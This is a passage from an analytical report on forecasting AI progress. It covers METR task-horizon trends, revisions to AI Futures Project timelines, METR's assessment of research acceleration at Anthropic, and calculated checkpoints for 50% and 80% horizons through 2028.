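|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
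| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision was mostly a response to new task-horizon data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters switched to TH1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They shortened their median doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Their median dates for top-expert-dominating AI also became about a year and a half earlier.

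The forecasters gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research sooner than the forecasters themselves did. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favor. They added that this was far from conclusive, since many other researchers expect a later date.

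In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the forecasting method more than the dates. It gave slightly earlier dates, with somewhat more confidence in them. The forecasts now assumed that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large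 by November.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They checked the date in several ways:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", meaning its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
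- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending AI company employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the project's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well gives a later date.

These methods aren't independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's reading of it. The authors also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

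### How long a horizon an automated coder needs

To turn a horizon trend into a date for an automated coder, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which AI could do the whole job. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his median for the required 80% horizon from three years of working time (about 6,000 hours) to one year (about 2,000 hours) because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows how much this choice matters compared with the doubling time. It starts with an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026, roughly that of Opus 4.6, and assumes a constant doubling time.

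| Required 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 work-years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | late 2031 |
| 3 work-years | 4 months | 12.6 | spring 2030 |
| 1 work-year | 4 months | 11.0 | autumn 2029 |

The shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The requirement has less effect because cutting it to a third removes only 1.6 doublings, while a shorter doubling time speeds up every doubling.

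Even the last of these dates is more than a year later than Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028. His forecast therefore depends on the horizon growing faster than it does now. In the AI Futures Project's model, this can happen because AI speeds up AI research or because growth is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the horizon kept doubling every four months without accelerating, the project's April forecast would look too early.

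The horizon requirement may have no right value. METR noted in its January list of limitations that AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, since it would not start to fail more often than people do at any task length. If so, the horizon must eventually grow superexponentially. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, and whether any finite horizon would be enough.

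They therefore added two other ways of estimating the date, one using AI company revenue and one using coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Coding uplift is their favorite. It equals 1 when AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the amount above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

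$$5 \text{ months} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

This gives May 2028, very close to the date he estimated in April from horizons. If an automated coder instead needs an uplift of 32, the median in the project's full model, the date moves back by less than four months. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to the required uplift than to the required horizon.

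Present uplift, however, is harder to measure than a horizon. Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study of developers suggested an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between these sources.

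### Forecasts from METR staff and Anthropic

In late 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about the 50% horizon they expected by the end of 2026. About half of the respondents were technical researchers. On average, 12 respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and 10 gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between the two averages gives a median of about 22 hours.

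METR's latest published result at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Reaching 22 hours by the end of 2026 would take three doublings in just over 13 months, or one about every 4.4 months. METR staff aren't insiders as defined here, because they don't work for a frontier AI company, but their forecast was much closer to the AI Futures Project's than to the panel's. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours.

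Anthropic has forecast task horizons as well as AGI. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The forecast is modest by insiders' standards, since with a four-month doubling time the 50% horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to two working weeks by about January 2027.

Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI", its term for something close to AGI, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but calls it too imprecise and unlikely to come true. The post also calls it unfortunate that Anthropic made no predictions about intermediate steps, which would have let outsiders see earlier whether the company was on course.

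### How the forecasts have scored so far

The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost certainly too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts' and 24 minutes of the superforecasters'. A horizon only 13% longer would beat all three, and nearly eight months of the year remained. The question may never have a clean answer, though, because METR has since moved to TH2.

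Superforecasters have underestimated AI before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months making and debating forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, explains that the organizers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and that the experts had given it 8.6%. One surprise among 172 questions is weak evidence about general accuracy, but both groups underestimated AI here, as they did on horizons.

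The METR staff did well on the checkable half of their poll. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours passed the lower mark by May. Nobody can tell whether any model has passed 32 hours on TH1.1, because the suite has too few long tasks, as the staff had feared.

The accuracy of the AI Futures Project's forecasts depends on which ones are checked. Its original scenario was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got this figure by averaging over categories of prediction, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. They were grading their own work, so it is to their credit that they preferred the lower figure. After seeing data up to July, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

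Their later forecasts have erred in the other direction. They predicted a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, slightly slower than the 3.6 months in summaries of METR's November results, although the comparison is rough because the task suite changed. They also underestimated how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic, as did others with good access to the evidence. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

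According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart. This doesn't affect the score for forecasts about METR's chart itself.

### How far each side moved its AGI date

The best example of insiders revising their forecasts in response to task horizons is from April 2026. Horizons had grown faster than they had assumed, so they moved their median dates for an automated coder and for AGI about a year and a half earlier. Mythos Preview's results came out in May, but the insiders' August dates were only slightly earlier than their April ones. This is reasonable, because forecasters have little reason to change their dates when a result matches what they expected.

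November's change depended on how much AI was already accelerating research, so it can't be attributed to task horizons, even though Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in less than three months. The same quantity had led the project to push its dates back in December 2025. Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

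Even sympathetic readers disagreed about the size of the revision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, and that some were now revising too far.

There is no equally clear case on record of insiders moving their dates later because horizons fell short. Lifland's move from 2033 to 2035 followed early results from the project's new model, and his earlier delay followed corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some developers down. How insiders would react to a missed checkpoint is therefore a matter of judgment.

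For generalists, there is no repeated AGI date to compare. The panel's next two waves, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects. The spring medians were also too early to reflect METR's findings at Anthropic. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect under several hypothetical conditions (METR, 2025). This comes closer to showing how a generalist would respond to a checkpoint, but the sample was small.

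The institute did ask one broader question twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. It asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The best 50% horizon grew several-fold between the two surveys. About three-quarters of these panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

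## Calculating the checkpoints for 2026, 2027 and 2028

If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it will reach about two work-weeks by the end of 2026, nearly four work-months by the end of 2027 and two and a half work-years by the end of 2028. If it doubles only once a year, it will reach just over two work-weeks by the end of 2028. The two paths start close together and measurement error is large, so a single result before 2027 is unlikely to show which path AI is following. The earliest useful checkpoint is an 80% horizon of eight hours by the end of 2026. It is useful mainly because the median superforecaster did not expect that horizon until 2028.

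### The formula and its starting point

With a constant doubling time, the horizon after *t* months is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D},$$

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *D* is the doubling time in months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 10.8 months before the end of the year. At four months per doubling, that leaves time for 2.7 doublings. Since 2^2.7 is about 6.5, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 78.

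METR's November update would be a better starting point if it gave a firm figure for a recent model. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work-week. That estimate is too vague to calculate from, and it comes from the TH2 suite, whose hours may not match those of TH1.1.

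The November result is still a useful check. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. For the start of that month, the four-month path gives about 40 hours (one work-week), the seven-month path 24 hours and the twelve-month path 18 hours. The result therefore fits the four-month path best, unless the change of suite raised the figure.

### Checkpoints for the 50% horizon

| End of | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
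|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 96 h (2.4 work-weeks) | 78 h (2 work-weeks) | 35 h (0.9 work-weeks) | 22 h (0.6 work-weeks) |
| 2027 | 970 h (5.8 work-months) | 620 h (3.7 work-months) | 115 h (2.9 work-weeks) | 45 h (1.1 work-weeks) |
| 2028 | 9,800 h (4.9 work-years) | 5,000 h (2.5 work-years) | 375 h (2.2 work-months) | 90 h (2.2 work-weeks) |

Small differences in the doubling time compound, so they affect the 2028 figure much more than the 2026 figure. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every four raises the 2026 figure by less than a quarter but nearly doubles the 2028 figure. The largest figure for 2026 is about four times the smallest, while the largest for 2028 is over a hundred times the smallest.

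Every figure in the table is above 16 hours, the limit of TH1.1's reliable range. Even a horizon that doubled only once a year would pass that limit before the end of 2026. TH1.1 therefore can't show which of these paths the 50% horizon is following, and a 50% checkpoint needs TH2 or another suite with longer tasks.

The two slower columns also assume that the slowdown began in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2026 and every seven months from then on, it would reach about 260 hours at the end of 2027 and 840 at the end of 2028. If it doubled yearly from January 2027, it would reach about 155 and 310 hours. A reading of 250 hours at the end of 2027 would therefore be well above the seven-month column but could still mean that growth had slowed to a seven-month doubling in January 2027.

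### Checkpoints for the 80% horizon

The most recent 80% horizon on TH1.1 is Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, from April 2026. The table below starts from 3.1 hours in mid-April.

| End of | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 h | 14 h | 7.2 h | 5.1 h |
| 2027 | 160 h (4 work-weeks) | 109 h (2.7 work-weeks) | 24 h (0.6 work-weeks) | 10 h |
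| 2028 | 1,640 h (9.8 work-months) | 870 h (5.2 work-months) | 78 h (1.9 work-weeks) | 20 h (half a work-week) |

The choice of starting model matters more here than in the 50% table. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, and doubling that every four months gives between seven and eight hours at the end of 2026, about half the figure in the table. Some accounts put the Mythos Preview horizon at four hours, and starting from there would raise every entry by 29%.

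A broader measure of ability gives a similar doubling time. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, about five points on this index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR had measured. At Epoch's estimated rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.7 months.

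Converting an index score into a horizon for one model is less reliable, and the two estimates below differ too much to replace a direct measurement. Naam estimates that AI completes 16-minute tasks 80% of the time in OpenAI's own research, and he puts the converted 80% horizon at 33 times that length, or about 8.8 hours. He also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to conclude that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

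### A published extrapolation with later dates

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, use METR's data to ask when companies might build software for themselves instead of buying it. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the 50% horizons of leading models released since 2023, leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours. The fit gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. They also fit a line to the data since 2019, which gives a longer doubling time.

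| Horizon | Fit since 2023 | Fit since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One work-week at 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| One work-month at 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| One work-month at 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| One work-year at 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Their date for a work-week is three months later than the date on the four-month path. Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Extended back to February 2026, their faster line is at only about seven hours, well below Opus 4.6. Starting from that line instead of from Opus 4.6 would lower every figure in the four-month column of the 50% table by about 40%, to around 46 hours at the end of 2026 and 2,900 hours at the end of 2028.

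A fitted line is safer if Opus 4.6's result was lucky, because it averages over many models, but it is too cautious if progress has recently sped up, because the older models pull it down. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to only the models released before February 2025 and compared it with later results. All eight leading models released afterwards had longer horizons than the line predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. That is nearly two doublings, or more than seven months of progress at the recent rate.

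To show how uncertain their dates are, they refitted the line to 10,000 random samples of the models. For a work-month at 50%, the middle 90% of the results ran from April 2027 to February 2028. This range reflects only the uncertainty from which models are in the data. The real range is wider because METR's tasks and the continuation of the trend are also uncertain.

### How long the paths take to separate

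Two paths with doubling times *D*₁ and *D*₂, where *D*₁ is shorter, differ after *t* months by

$$t\left(\frac{1}{D_1}-\frac{1}{D_2}\right) \text{ doublings}.$$

The four-month and seven-month doubling paths differ by two doublings, or a factor of four, after 2 ÷ (1/4 − 1/7), or about 19, months.

| Doubling times compared | Months to a fourfold difference | Date if growth slows in February 2026 | Date if growth slows in January 2027 |
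|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 months | 12 | February 2027 | January 2028 |
| 3.6 and 7 months | 15 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| 4 and 7 months | 19 | August 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 and 12 months | 34 | November 2028 | October 2029 |

By the same formula, the 3.6-month and four-month paths would take six years to differ fourfold, so no checkpoint up to the end of 2028 will be enough to show which is right. That hardly matters for this dispute, since both are fast.

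A fourfold difference is a sensible minimum because of the measurement error. Lee's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about one doubling. If errors of this size are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a forecaster who picks the path closer to the reading on that scale would choose wrongly about 16% of the time when the paths differ fourfold. At the end of 2026, the four-month and seven-month paths that diverged in February would differ only by a factor of 2.2, and the error rate would be about 28%.

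Measuring several models on one suite reduces this error only a little, because the models share the same tasks. But shared tasks make comparisons between models more precise, so it helps to rerun at least one older model whenever the suite changes.

### Eight hours at 80% as the first checkpoint

An 80% horizon of eight hours is a natural candidate because the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about almost exactly this milestone. Reaching it from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours takes 1.4 more doublings. It would arrive around the end of September 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, in early February 2027 if it doubles every seven months, and in late August 2027 if it doubles every twelve months. All three dates are earlier than the panel's median forecasts.

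The end of 2026 is a good deadline for testing those forecasts, but a poor one for measuring the doubling time. The seven-month path reaches 7.2 hours by then, close enough to the threshold that a small error could turn a miss into a pass. The table shows the chance of passing if readings have the same standard error of one doubling. It also includes a stricter checkpoint, one work-week by the end of 2027, for comparison.

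| Path | Chance of at least 8 h at 80% for end of 2026 | Chance of at least 40 h at 80% for end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 78% | 93% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 44% | 23% |
| Doubling every 12 months | 26% | 2% |
| Superforecasters' median of 3.5 h for end of 2026 | 12% | – |

A pass at the end of 2026 would be surprising if the superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours were right, but quite likely even if the doubling time had risen to seven months. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would still miss the checkpoint more than a fifth of the time. The work-week checkpoint distinguishes between the doubling times much better, but it comes a year later. It distinguishes between them less well if growth slows only in 2027, because the slower growth would then start from a longer horizon.

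METR's TH1.1 series covers models released through April 2026 and is no longer updated, according to Malo and colleagues, so someone would have to run a newer model on the old suite to get a like-for-like result. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any TH1.1 task, so the curve would be fitted to rather few failures. If METR publishes only a TH2 result, that result should count towards this checkpoint only after someone has measured a model on both suites to establish how their hours compare.

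### If each doubling takes less time than the last

The paths so far have a fixed doubling time, whereas many insiders expect doublings to get faster. In the simplest version, the first doubling takes *D* months and each later one takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

$$D\left(1+r+r^2+\dots+r^{n-1}\right)=D\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

When *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds *D*/(1−*r*), however many doublings there are. If the first doubling takes four months and *r* is 0.9, the second takes 3.6 months, the third takes about 3.2, and all the doublings finish within 40 months.

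| Each doubling's time as a share of the last | 50% horizon, end of 2026 | End of 2027 | Date by which all doublings finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 78 h | 620 h | never |
| 0.95 | 85 h | 1,100 h | October 2032 |
| 0.9 | 95 h | 3,100 h | June 2029 |
| 0.8 | 134 h | no finite value | October 2027 |

Real horizons will not become infinite as the formula implies, because limits on computing power, experiments and training time would surely intervene at some point. With *r* at 0.9, the twentieth doubling would take about 16 days, roughly the time METR needs to evaluate one model. The formula does show how sensitive a long forecast is to *r*. Changing *r* from 0.95 to 0.9 brings forward the date on which the calculated horizon becomes infinite by more than three years.

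Forecasters can't detect this kind of acceleration from early checkpoints. At the end of 2026, the path with *r* at 0.9 gives 95 hours, and steady doubling every 3.6 months gives 96. The accelerating path doesn't reach four times the four-month path until late November 2027. A forecaster who sees roughly 95 hours at the end of 2026 should not treat that as a sign of runaway progress.

One early prediction of acceleration has already failed. In tdo's LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that an accelerating curve published with *AI 2027* gave an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5 did little better in November. Mythos Preview came fairly close to four hours in April 2026, about four months late, so the prediction missed the date by less than the 2025 results suggested.

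The public trend since then doesn't show doublings getting steadily shorter either. The 50% horizon doubled about 3.6 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With *r* at 0.9, the doubling time would have fallen by nearly a third over that period, for example from four months to 2.7. Summaries of METR's November update give a doubling time of 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the estimates for 2025. But that figure is an average over many models, which responds slowly to recent changes, so it is better evidence against acceleration in 2025 than in late 2026.

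Economic models leave the question open. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, and each unit of computing power must do more research on the tasks AI can already handle. Doubling the total research effort so far must more than double both gains. Otherwise, discoveries become harder to make at a faster rate than AI gets better at making them.

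Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the gain in the range of tasks and 1.07 for the gain in efficiency, and each condition is met when its value is above 1. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and sustained acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. The task-range estimate uses horizon growth as an input, with a doubling time of four to seven months. Meeting a checkpoint would therefore support the condition that already looks easier to satisfy, but would be little evidence about efficiency, the more likely bottleneck.

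### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR examined test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, records of how much employees used AI, and internal surveys. METR's summary, quoted by Zvi, also lists about 15 interviews with key staff.

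For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The index has grown 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of a roughly twofold speedup applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

The estimate partly depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three internal models whose training finished between July and October. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models.

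METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, based on the interviews, the surveys and evidence that Anthropic later removed from the public report. Staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and does little research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

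Infobae also reports METR's reasons for doubting its estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

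Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and did so extensively. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR could still disclose what kinds of data it had seen and which findings depended on the missing evidence. It also compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic had issued in August and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some reason to think that the missing evidence does not count against the acceleration.

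Even if the twofold estimate is right, it does not establish the accelerating path. METR compared only two periods, and a single step up to a faster, constant rate would produce the same result as doubling times that keep getting shorter. Telling these apart takes at least three periods. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, which is consistent with continuing acceleration, but both figures fall within the interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

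### Whether spending explains the speed-up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano replied that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam, who describes their analysis, adds that it does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress will slow again if spending stops growing so quickly.

Their argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents can grow quickly. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to OpenAI figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The leading companies' revenue has also grown faster each year. Todd, in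 *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in 2026.

Spending and AI assistance are also hard to separate. If Anthropic pays to run thousands of agents and they speed up its research, an economist can correctly count the money as a larger input, and METR can correctly count the speedup as AI's contribution. These descriptions lead to different forecasts only if companies can't keep increasing the spending, or if the agents become so much more efficient that research keeps accelerating on a fixed budget.

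Naam has a different objection, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can double its rate of improvement without speeding up progress in the best available model, and a checkpoint tracks only the best model. OpenAI's data fit this explanation. OpenAI has gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two figures come from different versions of the index. This supports using a doubling time between 3.6 and a little over four months for the checkpoints, and gives no reason yet to halve it.

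## Choosing the success rate

A checkpoint should include both a 50% and an 80% horizon, from the same task suite and the same fit. Much unsupervised work would need success rates of 99% or more, but nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. Estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 range from 8 seconds to 10 minutes, depending on the curve used. In recent models, the 50% horizon has been four to ten times the 80% horizon, and some of that variation comes from the fitting method.

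### Half a day at 50%, an hour at 80%

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Both come from one fitted curve, which is so shallow that making a task ten times shorter improves the agent's odds of success only from even to about four to one.

Whether a model meets a checkpoint can depend on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours at a 50% success rate in February 2026. At 80%, its horizon was 2.8 doublings short of eight hours, a gap that would take about 11 months to close at four months per doubling.

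### Ord's constant-hazard model

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford offered a simple explanation for the decline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a long series of steps, the agent must get every step right, and its risk of failing is the same for each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through a task of length *h* then has a 25% chance at length 2*h* and 12.5% at 3*h*, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

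$$S(t)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Here *S* is the chance of success on a task of human time *t*, and *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving for the task length at which the chance equals *p* gives

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}, \qquad t_{80\%} = \frac{0.223}{0.693}\,h \approx 0.32\,h.$$

As a quick check, three tasks in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of *h*, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

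The model also determines how far the horizons at higher success rates lag behind the 50% horizon. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If they double every four months, the delays are about six and a half months and two years.

Ord judged that this curve fitted the results in METR's first paper about as well as METR's own curve did, and it has one adjustable number instead of two, but he made no formal comparison. He noticed that the people METR timed did not follow it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 0.4% on 12-hour tasks (Ord mistakenly gives 6.25%), but it was still above 20%.

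### Measured gaps between the two horizons

If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Every leading model below has a larger ratio.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | TH1 | 1 h 34 min | 20 min | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | about 4 h 50 min | 27 min | 11 |
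| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

Ratios of ten or more between the 50% and 80% horizons are probably too high. Failures on very easy tasks inflate the ratio by flattening the fitted curve. Errors in the human times have a similar effect, because labeling some long tasks as short and some short ones as long blurs the point at which the agent starts to fail. METR tried to correct for these errors by adding more noise to the times, seeing how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

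METR also compared how well several curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. For Opus 4.6, it implies horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 36 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. A ratio of five or six is therefore a better working assumption than ten, and it fits the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

### What the fitted curve implies at 99%

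On the logistic curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a ratio of ten improves its odds of success fourfold with every tenfold cut in task length:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 7 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 43 seconds | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 21 seconds | 99 to 1 | 99% |

Such a model could do half a day's work half the time, but could be trusted at 99% only with tasks of about 20 seconds. Other reasonable curves give very different 99% horizons for Opus 4.6, which are calculated below from the 50% and 80% horizons. The Weibull curve, which comes from the statistics of survival times, lets the hazard change as a task goes on.

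| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds |
| METR's standard logistic curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 20 seconds |
| Logistic curve with one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |
| Standard curve, if the model had passed every run under 15 minutes | 9 h | just over 2 h | 4 minutes |
| Constant hazard | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 10 minutes |

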